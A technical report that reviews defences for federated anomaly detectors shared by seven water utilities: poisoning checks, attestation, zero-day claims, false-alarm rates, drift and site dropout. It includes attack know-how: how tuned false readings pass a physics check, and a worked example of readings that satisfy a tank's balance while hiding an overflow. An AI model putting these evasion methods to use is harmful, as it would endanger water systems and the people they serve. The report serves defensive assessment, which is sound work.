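The physical check accepted all 25 blocks of honest data from three water systems. On two of the systems, it rejected every fabrication that disturbed the links between sensors. Four of the seven aggregation rules in the comparison accepted between 73% and 100% of the updates trained on such data. However, the check cannot detect a site that trains on honest data and then tampers with the update. It accepted all such cases, so a federation needs both kinds of defence.

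The check's coverage depends on the meters. With nine relations, it covered 20 of 35 recorded attacks on the treatment plant, compared with 12 for a more cautious set of five. The researchers introduced the larger set after the smaller one missed a ten-hour attack, so its result partly reflects tuning on the same attacks. The second test plant imitates a distribution network. Its consumption is unmetered, as in many real networks, and the software found no reliable tank balance. The check covered three of 14 attacks there.

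The change may also be too small for a level sensor to register. The level in B's tank rises by only 0.8 millimetres in five seconds, the interval used at the test plants, so B would have to compare readings over several minutes.

A well-informed attacker can adjust the false readings until they satisfy the relations. After this adjustment, 38 of 60 poisoned batches passed on the treatment plant, and all six passed on the third system, a simulated city network. But the adjustment weakens the poison by distorting the readings. This weakening and the rejection of the remaining batches together removed 78% of the damage across five aggregation rules (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). With the smaller set of relations, rejecting batches added no significant benefit beyond that of the adjustment.

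The aggregator must not see the raw readings, so each site would use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show its compliance. The site commits to a batch of 1,024 rows, the aggregator picks 32 at random, and the site proves that no more than one of them breaks a relation. A laptop took 12 seconds to produce a proof, and the aggregator took 0.3 seconds to check it. Honest batches passed 98.5% of the time. With seven sites, the aggregator still has a 10% chance of excluding at least one honest utility in each round.

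The method assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that the site trains on the data it submitted for checking. The proof does not tie the update to that data. An intruder at G could submit last month's genuine readings, pass the check and train on something else. The simulated sites in the experiments also shared one set of relations, whereas each of the seven utilities would need its own. Somebody would have to confirm that E's relations are correct, and the obvious person to ask is the contractor.

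### What attestation can vouch for

*Attestation* lets one computer prove to another which software it is running. A protected chip measures the software and signs the result together with a fresh random number, so nobody can reuse an old result. The aggregator rejects updates from machines whose measurements do not match its list of approved versions.

Attestation stops an outsider from posing as an eighth utility, which matters because every robust rule depends on the number of sites. It does little against poisoned data. Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, combined attestation with two other defences and tested each separately. In their simulation, 100 devices learned to recognise network intrusions, and 30 of them trained on false labels. Accuracy was 67.8% without any defence and 68.1% with attestation alone, a difference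 well within the variation between runs. The corrupted devices ran approved software on bad data, so their signatures were valid.

Most of the improvement came from a filter that examines which input features each updated model relies on and removes updates that differ too much from a reference. Accuracy rose to 91.4% with the filter and to 93.2% with all three defences. The filter needs a common set of validation data on the servers that combine the updates, so the seven utilities would still have to share some readings. Accuracy fell to 78.4% when 40% of the devices were corrupt. An attacker who made small changes over 50 rounds reduced accuracy by 7.3 percentage points without triggering the filter. The researchers emulated the protected chip in software, so they did not test the hardware that the guarantee depends on.

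Zhang and colleagues extend attestation from the installed software to the training run. A recorder in a protected part of the processor logs which instructions the training program executes and how it handles important values, such as the learning rate, the loaded data and the gradients. The aggregator accepts an update only if the log matches the expected course of training. On small Raspberry Pi computers, the method lengthened training by 9% to 20%. It reduced the success of their backdoor attacks to zero in every test.

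That result is less surprising than it sounds, because all the attacks interfered with the training program, which the recorder monitors. Zhang and colleagues assume that the recorder, the processor and the monitoring code are sound, and they state that the method does not directly defend against attacks on sensors. If the contractor's technician changes the archive at E before training starts, the program loads the false readings and processes them correctly. A site also passes attestation if it runs the approved version of the software and that version contains flaws, such as the three in FLARE before NVIDIA published them.

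Combining the physical check with the attested training run would let the recorder confirm that a site trained on the same data that passed the check, which the zero-knowledge proof does not establish. Neither paper tests this combination. It would stop an intruder at G from submitting one set of readings and training on another, and it would catch many fabricated readings that break the balance of a tank. But the relations used in the physical check come from a record that everybody assumes to be correct. If the contractor had already installed the faulty meter software when E, F and G made that record, the relations would fit the faulty meters, and all three sites would pass both checks in every round.

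## Whether federated detectors recognise attacks they were not trained on

If an attacker gets past every check on data and updates and begins to interfere with a pump, the utilities' detector may still detect the interference. Many papers offer this as the answer to zero-day vulnerabilities, because defenders do not need to know the flaw if a federated intrusion detector can recognise a previously unseen attack by its effects.

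### Learning attacks or learning normal operation

Some detectors are classifiers that learn a boundary between normal records and attacks from labelled examples. A new kind of attack may fall on either side of that boundary. If all the labelled attacks used absurd pressure values, for example, the classifier may learn to reject absurd values but accept false ones that are plausible.

Other detectors, such as the seven utilities' autoencoder, learn only from normal operation and raise an alarm when readings differ too much from it. They can therefore, in principle, catch an attack that nobody has described. But the attack must change something the detector measures, and the change must exceed ordinary variation. A detector that measures only tank levels would miss an intruder who only copies files from the sensor archive, because copying files doesn't change the levels.

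Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) note in *A False Sense of Security?* that detectors trained only on normal data generally find fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. Many researchers therefore include attacks in the training data, but still present the result as a detector of unknown anomalies.

### Removing one attack type from training

A standard evaluation divides the records at random, with perhaps 80% for training and 20% for testing. Both parts then contain the same types of attack, so a score of 99% shows only that the detector recognises attacks like those it was trained on. To imitate an unknown attack, researchers hold one type out:

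1. They remove every example of one attack type from the training data.
2. They train the detector on everything else.
3. They test it on the removed type and record its *recall*, the share of attack records that it flags.
4. They repeat the procedure for each of the other types.

Kus and colleagues did this with three published industrial detectors, all trained on labelled attacks. The detectors were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; a support vector machine, which computes a boundary between classes; and a BLSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in both directions. The data came from a small gas pipeline built for security research, with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. They contain 35 types of attack in seven categories.

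The random forest flagged 97.8% of malicious parameter commands when it was trained on that category and 2.2% when it was not. The BLSTM's recall on malicious commands that switch equipment from one state to another fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when that category was left out of training. Some categories were still easy to detect without training on them. The random forest and the BLSTM caught practically all attacks that used malicious function codes, although the support vector machine caught only 54.1%.

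Three attacks in one category help to explain the difference. The data set describes all three as random false values for the pressure. Two of them used values such as 0 or $6.9 \times 10^{31}$, and the detectors found these attacks without having been trained on them. The third, which a plant operator would also find hardest to spot, mostly used values within the normal range, such as 7.52. Recall on this attack fell sharply for all three detectors when they had no training examples of it.

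*Precision*, the share of alarms that are real, fell by at most 1.6 percentage points in these experiments, so a team that looked only at precision would not have noticed a problem. In a further experiment, Kus and colleagues trained each detector on a single attack type, and it mostly learned to recognise only that type. They concluded that the detectors behaved much more like a list of known attack signatures than like anomaly detectors.

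The study covers one data set and three detectors. Kus and colleagues wanted to include more detectors, but they received no software for four other publications, and attempts to rebuild those detectors did not reproduce the published results. The findings are good evidence against claims that classifiers recognise attacks they were not trained on, but they do not show how a detector trained only on normal operation would have performed.

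### What a held-out attack can stand for

A held-out attack is left out of the model's training data, but researchers still had to think of it, carry it out on a test plant and record it with the available sensors. Testing on held-out attacks therefore measures how well a detector trained on some attacks in a collection detects others in the same collection.

Even a perfect result is weak evidence about attacks outside it. Suppose a detector catches all seven categories when each is held out in turn. If future kinds of attack came at random from the same source as these seven, the 95% upper limit on the share that the detector misses would be

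$$1-0.05^{1/7}\approx 35\%$$

This is the formula for a test without failures, applied to kinds of attack instead of episodes. Adding a million more packets of the same seven kinds would not lower the limit. Attackers also do not choose kinds of attack at random, since they prefer those the detector misses.

Recent work on company networks also suggests that detectors generalise mainly to attacks similar to those they were trained on. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites an experiment by Sarhan and others in which detectors caught most of the attack classes held out of training but failed on groups whose features differed markedly from the training attacks. The paper's own hold-out tests showed the same pattern. Such a detector is useful against variants of known malware, but it could miss a new attack path through a pump controller if the attack resembles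 nothing in the training data.

Some researchers simulate attacks that are missing from the training data. In *A Scalable Approach to Internet of Things and Industrial Internet of Things*, Agbedanu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that their detector caught every simulated zero-day attack. Some of these attacks came from classes held out of training, and the rest came from a generative network, a model that produces new records resembling its training data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* criticises studies for using generated samples without checking whether they behave like new families of attack. The detector in *A Scalable Approach* also adjusts its memory according to its recent accuracy, but calculating that accuracy requires knowing which traffic was hostile, which nobody would yet know during a real zero-day attack.

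A test can also produce a high score through its definition of a novel attack. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) counts a record as a zero-day attack if a measure of its distance reaches a threshold, so the reported accuracy of 99.07% on novel attacks measures agreement with a distance rule. A real attack whose records lay close to normal traffic would be mislabelled, and the detector's failure to flag it would be scored as correct.

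The best result for unseen attacks comes from electricity substations. *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on 700 classes of attack, which can also take example records as input. The researchers counted a failure whenever a detector's accuracy on any one attack was below 80% or it raised any false alarm on normal data. The common methods each failed at least once, but the researchers' best model never did, even on held-out attacks and without examples. Training on so many classes probably helps, because a new attack is then more likely to resemble one in the training data. Few water utilities could assemble 700 classes of attack on their pumps, and the result covers only the kinds of attack that the researchers generated.

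### A federated defence tested on floods and botnets

*Autonomous federated defense for zero-day threats in IIoT* (2026) describes a system closer to the utilities' situation. Eight small computers at the edge of an industrial network each run an agent, a program that monitors traffic and chooses a response. The agent summarises every ten seconds of traffic by features such as its randomness, the number of industrial commands and the time between packets. It learns by *reinforcement learning*, using a numerical reward that rises for correct detection and falls for false alarms and disruption. A server combines the agents' parameters by federated averaging.

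The system reached a recall of 93% and an F1 score of 0.92, with false alarms on 4.1% of normal windows. To imitate zero-day attacks, the researchers excluded whole classes of attack from training, such as a flood of web requests from the TON_IoT data set and the Bashlite malware from N-BaIoT.

Both are poor stand-ins for an attack on a water utility, where an intruder might use a technician's stolen account to change one pump setting at night. A flood is conspicuous because it works by sending too much traffic. Bashlite hijacks devices and links them into a botnet, as does Mirai, the other malware in N-BaIoT.

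The excluded attack classes also appeared in the validation data, which developers normally use to choose settings. If the researchers used the validation data that way, these attacks influenced the design before the final test. Training began with a central phase on pooled traffic that contained both normal and anomalous patterns, so the system does not rely only on a model of normal behaviour. This phase also requires sharing data, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

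The researchers also ran harder scenarios on a network simulator. In one, a simulated zero-day attack, they injected encrypted bursts and command sequences that were absent from training. In another, they falsified temperatures, pressures and flows so that each value stayed within its permitted limits but was inconsistent with the others. The system contained the zero-day attack after an average of 4.8 seconds by automatically isolating devices, which creates its own risks in a plant. In most of its classification errors, the system mistook zero-day attacks for falsified sensors or the reverse, which matters little if both lead to an alarm.

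These scenarios are better evidence than the held-out classes, although the same team designed the attacks and the defence. The paper says that excluding a class from training does not fully reproduce attackers who adapt or malware that changes its form. It also notes that working plants differ from the simulations in how often events occur and how many false alarms people will tolerate.

### Why most alarms would be false

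A false-alarm rate of 4.1% produces many false alarms over a year, which has 3,153,600 ten-second windows. If utility A runs this detector all year and an attacker is active for one hour, or 360 windows, a recall of 93% means the detector flags 335 of them. It also flags 4.1% of the 3,153,240 normal windows, which makes 129,283 false alarms, or 354 a day, so only one alarm in 387 is real.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of windows that contain an attack, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

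$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Test data hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. About 22% of the packets in the gas pipeline data belong to attacks, and 7.28% of the samples in WUSTL-IIoT-2021, another collection of industrial traffic. The same detector, with the same $r$ and $f$, would look very different at each of these shares:

| Share of records that are attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
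|---|---|
| 22%, as in the gas pipeline data | 86% |
| 7.28%, as in WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 64% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.011%, one hour a year | 0.26% |

If utility A wants half of its alarms to be real, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.011%, which is almost 400 times lower and would still produce roughly one false alarm a day.

Utility A could instead sound the alarm only after three flagged windows in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 354 a day to fewer than one, and an hour-long attack would still almost certainly set off the alarm. They are not independent, because when a crew flushes a water main, readings may look abnormal for an hour, and every window in that hour is likely to be flagged. The utilities should therefore apply their intended alarm rule to their own recordings and count the false alarms per week, because they cannot work out from a rate per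 window how many interruptions an operator will face.

### A digital twin under adaptive attack

Physics offers another way to check an alarm. Sayghe, Alahmadi and Gharawi (2026), in *A digital twin and deep-learning ensemble for cyber attack detection*, combine learned detectors with a digital twin that runs alongside the plant and corrects itself with live measurements. Each step works as follows:

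1. The twin predicts the next sensor readings from its estimate of the plant's state and the commands sent to pumps and valves.
2. The difference between the actual and the predicted readings, the *residual*, gives a physics score.
3. Three learned detectors, one of them an autoencoder, give a second score for how unusual the readings are.
4. The system combines the two scores. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold and either the physics score is high or the learned score exceeds a stricter limit.

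The last condition suppresses alarms about readings that are unusual but physically consistent, such as those from a rare but legitimate way of running the plant. It also makes the system less sensitive to attacks whose false readings are physically consistent.

No attack influenced the training or the weights in the main test, which is an important strength of its design. Using data from a water treatment plant called SWaT, Sayghe and colleagues trained the system on seven days of normal operation, set the weights on an eighth normal day and tested on the next three days, which contained all 41 attack scenarios. The system had a precision of 97.6%, a recall of 96.2% and an F1 score of 96.9%. Without the twin, the F1 score fell by 3.1 percentage points.

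In the main comparison, every false-positive rate equals 100% minus the precision. It is therefore the share of alarms that were false in that test, and a utility cannot use it to calculate false alarms per day. Sayghe and colleagues describe good results on two other processes as transfer between industries, but they trained and tuned the system afresh on each one. This shows that engineers can refit the method to a new plant, but a federation needs a model that still works at a plant whose data contributed little to it.

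In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the detector and searched for changes that would evade it. The attacker started from 1,000 randomly chosen windows of normal operation and could alter each reading by at most 3% of the sensor's range. An attack succeeded if it escaped detection for one second. The system detected 68.3% of these attacks, compared with 28.4% for a standard detector.

This is a considerable improvement, but it does not measure the chance of noticing an overflow. The overflow at utility B takes two hours, which gives the detector far more opportunities than one second does. But a pattern of changes that works for one second may keep working, and an attacker hiding a rise of more than a metre must alter the readings by much more than the test allowed. Sayghe and colleagues did not test attacks that both pursue a physical goal and adapt to the detector.

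Federated learning makes the adaptive attacker more realistic. Every site receives the global model, so an intruder at G has a copy of the detector that protects A and can test false readings on it without setting off an alarm anywhere. If 31.7% of attempts evade detection, as in the test, the intruder needs about three attempts on average to find one that works. The copy removes most of the guesswork, although a reading that evades it may still be caught at A, where the alarm threshold and current readings may differ from G's.

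Sayghe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee detection of an attack that respects both the physics and the learned picture of normal operation. Elsewhere in the same paper, they argue that stealthy attackers cannot satisfy both at once. The acknowledgement is correct, as the tank at B shows. While the pump delivers 180 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 60, suppose the attacker makes the flow meter report 120, lowers the reported pump speed to match and makes the level sensor show a rise of 0.3 metres an hour instead of 0.6. The false readings satisfy the tank's balance exactly:

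$$\frac{120-60}{200}=0.3$$

If the pump often runs at two thirds of its capacity, the readings look normal. After two hours the screen shows a rise of 0.6 metres, but the real level has risen by 1.2 metres and water is overflowing. Better training would not help, because nothing in the data distinguishes this night from an ordinary one. The utility would need a measurement that the attacker does not control.

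### Attackers outside the scope of the study

A study can report excellent figures because it leaves out difficult attackers. *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (Gambo and Almulhem, 2026) presents EFAH-ZTM, which divides an industrial network into segments so that an intruder in one cannot move to another. A federated autoencoder learns to reproduce network traffic, and software groups similar traffic into segments. Each segment receives a risk score based on the autoencoder's error and how poorly the segment's members fit the group. The system blocks all traffic between segments and allows traffic within a segment only if its risk is low.

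With the best settings, the segments had a *purity* of 0.9990, which means that nearly every segment contained almost only normal or almost only hostile traffic. A single segment containing all the samples would already have a purity of about 0.927, because 92.72% of them are normal. The weakest combination of methods in the study scored 0.938. The best combination put hardly any hostile traffic in mostly normal segments, which is more informative than its purity.

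Gambo and Almulhem did not leave any attack type out of training to test for unknown attacks. They also derived the candidate risk thresholds from the test data. They acknowledge that one hostile record can go undetected among normal ones, because a segment's risk is an average. The median segment in the best combination has 19 records. If one record had the maximum risk of 1 and the other 18 had a risk of 0.05, the average would be 0.10. At the study's example threshold of about 0.26, the system would allow this traffic.

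The most important restriction is that the attacker can compromise a single device but cannot tamper with the aggregator or poison the training. Gambo and Almulhem state this and refer to separate research on secure federated learning. Dividing the work between papers is normal, but it becomes a problem when a utility combines their methods. Detector studies assume honest training, while robust aggregation studies assume a limited number of corrupted sites. An intruder who reaches E, F and G through their contractor can violate both assumptions, and neither group of studies has tested the combination.

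The choice of data narrows the scope further. Each of the main data sets contains a fixed collection of attacks or faults:

| Data set | What it records | Attacks or faults | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pipeline | Traffic of a small test pipeline | 35 types in seven categories | Kus and colleagues |
| SWaT | 51 signals from a water treatment test plant over 11 days | 41 scenarios | Sayghe and colleagues |
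| WADI | 123 sensors in a test water network over 16 days | 15 types | Sayghe and colleagues |
| Tennessee Eastman | 52 variables of a chemical process over 48 hours | 20 faults | Sayghe and colleagues |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | About 1.2 million samples of traffic from an industrial testbed | Scanning, command injection, denial of service, backdoors | Gambo and Almulhem |
| TON_IoT | Network traffic and sensor data from a laboratory | Several classes, including floods | *Autonomous federated defense for zero-day threats in IIoT* |
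| N-BaIoT | Traffic of infected devices, not industrial in origin | Mirai and Bashlite | *Autonomous federated defense for zero-day threats in IIoT* |

These collections are public, so developers can study the attacks before designing a detector, even if they exclude those attacks from its training data. The industrial sets also come from individual test plants or processes, so researchers have to create a federation's sites artificially. Gambo and Almulhem divided WUSTL-IIoT-2021 among ten virtual sites. In *Cyber-Security in Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructure*, Ezulike, Makura and colleagues simulated 50 sites using data that included SWaT. They report an average F1 score of about 92.4% and better resilience to zero-day attacks than with central training. Because the sites are artificial, the experiment cannot show whether an attack that is obvious at one utility would look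 normal at another.

### What the utilities can claim

The seven utilities can improve on most of these tests with little extra work. Their autoencoder learns from normal operation, so all twelve attacks on their list can serve as unseen attacks, as long as nobody uses them to set the alarm threshold or to adjust the model after a poor result. An outside specialist could add several attacks that the developers do not know about until the test is over. Some of these should use false readings that stay within the normal range and satisfy the tank's balance.

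If the detector finds nine of the twelve listed attacks and two of the specialist's four, with three false alarms a week at each utility, the assurance case can state these results for the tested version of the model and name the attacks the detector missed. The results support the claim that the detector gives operators an additional chance to notice certain kinds of interference, including some that its developers had not anticipated, and can justify running it alongside other protections. They do not justify claiming that it recognises zero-day attacks, because how an intruder gets in does not determine what the intruder then does to the pumps. An intruder who exploits a zero-day flaw may carry out an obvious attack that the detector catches, while one who uses a stolen password may carry out a subtle attack that it misses.

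The utilities also cannot simply multiply their estimate of risk by the detector's miss rate. Suppose they estimate a 10% chance each year that an intruder reaches the pump controls at A, and a detector has caught 93% of held-out attacks. Multiplying 10% by the remaining 7% gives a 0.7% chance of an unnoticed attack, but only if the intruder chooses an attack without regard to the detector. An intruder who has tested attacks on G's copy of the model will choose one that it misses, so the chance of an unnoticed attack is then close to 10%. If the intruder has also poisoned the model, the 93% detection rate no longer applies. The assurance case should record the copy at G as a defeater of any claim based on the detection rate, and this remains a residual doubt as long as every site receives the same model.

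## Failures without an attacker outside the tested conditions

The detector can also fail when nobody interferes with it. In a week of hard frost, which the utilities' tests did not include, mains burst and people leave taps running to keep their pipes from freezing. The town served by utility B might then use 150 cubic metres an hour at night instead of 60. With the pump running, B's tank rises by 0.15 metres an hour, but the trained model predicts about 0.6. The alarm may sound all night even though every reading is correct. If the operators raise the alarm threshold to stop the false alarms, they may miss a level sensor that freezes in the same week.

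### How a plant leaves its tested conditions

Unlike the frost, some changes are lasting. If B installs a larger pump, the model's baseline for normal operation stays out of date. Engineers call such a change in the data *drift*. *Advanced behavioral malware detection* (El-Hajj and Zeineddine, 2026) describes a system that detects malicious software on computers. The system watches for drift and retrains its model automatically, with an average recovery time of 4.2 minutes. In a waterworks, a flow meter that slowly loses accuracy also produces drift, and automatic retraining would make the model treat the faulty readings as normal. Somebody has to find out whether the process or the meter has changed, which takes longer than four minutes.

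Sensor faults do the most harm when they get into the training data unnoticed. If the level sensor at E sticks several nights a month and nobody marks those nights in the archive, the alarm at B becomes less likely to sound when B's own sensor sticks, just as it would if an attacker had poisoned the data.

Equipment also differs between sites. If G has variable-speed pumps and the others mostly have pumps that are either on or off, the training data include little that resembles normal operation at G. *Anomaly Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Stations Using Federated Learning* (2025) criticises existing evaluations for overlooking such differences in systems and data. Dividing one plant's records among artificial sites leaves out differences in equipment. *On the Tradeoffs of On-Device Generative Models in Federated Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) does this with five stretches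 of operation at SWaT.

A protection can also fail without an attacker when conditions differ from those tested. In the physical check proposed by Nijsse and colleagues, the worst block of honest data violated the physical relations in 0.51% of its rows, below the limit of 1%, but every block came from the same plant as the relations. If E installs a larger pump, most rows recorded while the pump is running could violate the old relation between pump and flow, and the aggregator would reject E's honest updates until somebody derived a new relation.

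The cause can also be equipment that nobody thought of as part of the system. Suppose a remote tank at F reports its level by radio, and the receiver repeats the last value whenever the link fails. The engineers removed these periods from the archive before the replay, so the test includes no radio failures. In operation, every radio failure looks like a stuck sensor because the reading stops changing.

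### A detector that ranks well and misses half

Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, measured how much differing data can cost. They trained the same simple classifier once on all the data in one place and once by federated averaging across ten simulated sites. Eight sites held records from industrial and other connected devices, and two held records from medical devices. About 95% of the medical test records were anomalous, compared with 47% of the others. The results for all sites together were:

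| Measure | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Precision | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Anomalies missed, out of 15,420 | 101 | 7,246 |
| False alarms, out of 7,278 normal records | 484 | 14 |

The classifier gives each record a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm above 0.5. Recall is the share of anomalies that score above this threshold. *AUC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record, so it does not depend on any one threshold.

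A detector can have a perfect AUC but low recall. Suppose three normal records score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and four anomalies score 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. Every anomaly scores higher than every normal record, so the AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 catches only two of the four anomalies, a recall of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch all four without a false alarm. In the study, federated training similarly pushed many anomalies' scores below 0.5 while hardly changing the order of the scores.

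The loss was very uneven. Recall was 0.917 on the industrial and other connected devices but 0.290 on the medical devices, which accounted for 93% of the missed anomalies.

Robalino-Díaz and colleagues then rescaled the scores and kept the threshold at 0.5. Recall on the medical records rose to 0.990, and they conclude that much of the loss came from calibration. But balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of normal records that the model does not flag, fell from 0.645 to 0.607. The rescaled model therefore raised false alarms on 78% of normal medical records. Few medical test records were normal, so these false alarms barely affected precision. At a water utility, where almost every record is normal, operators would switch such a detector off.

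With a recall of 0.530, the seven utilities would together miss 14 of their roughly 30 episodes a year, compared with about one every five years at 0.993. The detector with the lower recall might seem more trustworthy, because nearly all its alarms are real. The replay of 60 recorded episodes would reveal its low recall, with about 28 expected misses, unless the failures were concentrated at a site with few episodes.

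These figures do not predict results at water utilities, because medical monitors and industrial networks differ from each other far more than two waterworks do, and the researchers deliberately used plain averaging with no correction for heterogeneous data. The classifier's inputs also included the proportion of anomalous events in each record, which would not be available to a live detector. The test-set sizes given for individual sites do not match the amounts of data listed for them, so the site-by-site results deserve little weight.

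Methods designed for heterogeneous data can do much better. In *FedP3E* (2025), sites exchange summaries of typical examples. It reports 95.11% accuracy on malware traffic from infected devices when the data differ severely between sites and 99.57% when they differ slightly, so the error rate is still about eleven times as high in the severe case.

### An average that hides one site

Suppose the detector catches 99% of episodes at six utilities and 50% at G. The average is

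$$\frac{6\times 99\% + 50\%}{7} = 92\%$$

If the utilities require an average of 90%, the detector passes, even though it does no better than chance at G. The results at the other six utilities don't help the operators at G, and none of those six benefits from G's failure.

Weighting can hide the problem further. If each site is weighted by its amount of data, G's share is 7% and the average is 95.6%. If each episode counts equally and G supplied two of the 60 in the replay, the expected result is 97.4%, with a 25% chance that the detector catches both of G's episodes and the test shows no failure at G.

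*Federated Low-Rank Koopman Learning for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection in IoT Systems* (2026) averages its scores over sites. The share of anomalous records per site ranges from 0.4% to 27% in one of its data collections and from 0% to 98% in two others, so the average combines very different tests. Recall is undefined for a site with no anomalies. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues had one such site and entered zeros for it.

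The utilities should therefore set a minimum for every site and report the worst result next to the average. This needs much more evidence, because supporting the 4.9% limit on missed episodes separately at each utility would take 60 clean episodes per utility, or 420 in total. Their archives would take 14 years to supply that many. They can create additional episodes by editing genuine recordings from each site so that the level stays constant while the pump runs. This would probably reveal a recall of 50% at G within an afternoon, but the test would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody decides to simulate.

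Each site can also set its own alarm threshold, as in *On the Tradeoffs of On-Device Generative Models in Federated Predictive Maintenance Systems*. This helps when a common threshold puts normal and abnormal readings at G on the same side, but only if the model scores them differently.

### Sites that drop out, report late or join

Federations of phones often lose participants and replace them with others. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026) explain in *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* that a federation of a few organisations cannot do this, because each one holds a large share of the data and some of it may exist nowhere else. If G is the only utility with a hilltop reservoir and its connection fails for a month, no other site can supply that kind of data. The model may also gradually lose what it learned from G as training continues without G's data.

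A missing site can make the test result look better. If G is also offline during the evaluation, the average in the example rises from 92% to 99%, because it no longer includes G's low result. Stricker and colleagues found that evaluations on image, tabular and time-series data are often too optimistic when participants fail and the data are skewed. A report on a federated model should therefore state which sites took part in the evaluation.

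Losing a site also gives the others more influence on the model. If A drops out and the aggregator reweights the remaining data, the combined share of E, F and G rises from 25% to 36%. A mistake by their contractor then affects the model more than it did in the tests.

Late updates can have the same effect as missing ones. The two-hour time limit that keeps a lost connection at F from blocking the round also excludes any site that trains too slowly. This could exclude A, which has the most data to process, from every round. Stricker and colleagues also describe sites that send wrong results by accident. For example, a misconfigured program might calculate accuracy when the coordinator asked for precision, and the number would still arrive on time and look plausible.

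Experiments with injected failures give a wide range of results:

- In *Flotilla* (2025), 89 of 208 participants stopped for good during training, and the final accuracy was nearly the same as without failures. All participants had similar data, so the survivors could replace what was lost.
- *AuditFL* (2026) injected missing updates, invalid updates and unavailable files. Accuracy changed by a few tenths of a percentage point, even at high failure rates, in experiments repeated with only three random starting points.
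- *Semi-Supervised Federated Learning via Dual Contrastive Learning and Soft Labeling* (2025) is closer to industry, with data on bearing faults. Accuracy fell from 96.71% to 96.09% without one participant's contribution and to 93.57% without three.
- *Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Distributed Asynchronous Federated Learning with Adaptive Termination Detection* (2025) reports a gradual decline as more participants fail. It also warns against running all participants on a single machine, where they compete for the processor and delay each other.

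Given these results, losing one utility for a few rounds is unlikely to ruin the detector everywhere. But the results are overall accuracies, so they do not show how well the detector would work at the missing site, which still receives the global model when it reconnects.

A new member changes the system more than a missing one does. If utility H joins with as much data as A, it supplies 23% of the total, all from equipment that no test covered, and A's share falls from 30% to 23%. H may also change the model's inputs from the other members. Suppose the software scales tank levels by dividing them by their standard deviation across all sites. If H's tall water towers raise that standard deviation from one metre to two, a 1.2-metre rise at B becomes 0.6 units instead of 1.2. An alarm threshold chosen before H joined may then be too high for B.

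### Condition monitoring when half the nodes fail

In *Federated Learning for Efficient Condition Monitoring and Anomaly Detection*, Marfo, Tosh and Moore tested a federated monitor built to withstand node failures. They used recordings from two test rigs, one with bearings run until they failed and one with a hydraulic system. They simulated ten sites on a single computer. Each site saves its state regularly, and more often when a failure seems likely, so that it can resume training after a failure. The aggregator gives more weight to sites with accurate detection, normal sensor behaviour and stable predictions.

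Without failures, the monitor reached 99.5% accuracy on the bearings and 98.3% on the hydraulic system, compared with 90.1% and 89.4% for federated averaging. When the researchers let sites drop out at rates of up to 0.5, accuracy on the bearings stayed above 85%. They present this as resilience, and their method did decline more slowly than the alternatives. But the error rate on the bearings could still be as high as 15%, thirty times the 0.5% without failures.

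| Fault | Injected in the experiments? |
|---|---|
| Sites dropping out | Yes, at rates of up to 0.5 |
| Wear and failure of the monitored machinery | Present in the recordings |
| Faulty sensors | No |
| Late updates | No |
| Drift in normal operation | No |
| Failure of the aggregator | No |

The absence of faulty sensors matters because the weighting is meant to deal with them. The sensor part of a site's weight is

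$$\gamma_i = \exp\left(-\frac{|\sigma_i-\sigma_{\text{ref}}|}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the current variance of the site's readings and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ the variance at calibration. A stuck sensor has a variance of zero, so $\gamma_i$ falls to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. With seven otherwise equal sites, the faulty one would still contribute 6% of the model instead of 14%. A sensor that always reads half a metre too high has the same variance as before and keeps its full weight. A healthy site where summer demand doubles the variance gets 0.37, exactly like the stuck sensor. An experiment with injected sensor faults would probably have revealed this. Marfo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more validation in other plants and that it relies on records of past failures, which a young federation does not have.

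### Freeze, retest or approve in advance

Every training round changes the parameters and produces a new global model, which can perform much worse than the last one even if the software, sites and data stay the same. In the experiment by Robalino-Díaz and colleagues, all three stayed the same for 20 rounds, but recall fell from 0.980 after round 12 to 0.608 after round 13. It recovered to 0.915 in round 16 and fell to 0.373 in round 19. If they had tested the model from round 12 and put the next one into service, the test would have greatly overstated the recall of the detector in use.

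The utilities can deal with this in three ways. Suppose that a full test, with a replay at every site, all twelve attacks and a count of false alarms, takes 15 working days, and that they would otherwise retrain every month. The costs below rest on these invented figures:

| Policy | Test work in the first year | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the tested model | 15 days | The model does not learn about new pumps, new members or changed demand |
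| Retest every version | 180 days | Each version enters service three weeks late |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | 52 days | A harmful change may lie inside the approved range |

Freezing the model means that the test evidence still describes the model in use, but the plants keep changing, so the model later misses episodes and raises false alarms. Retesting every version provides the best evidence but would take most of one engineer's year, which seven small organisations may not be able to afford.

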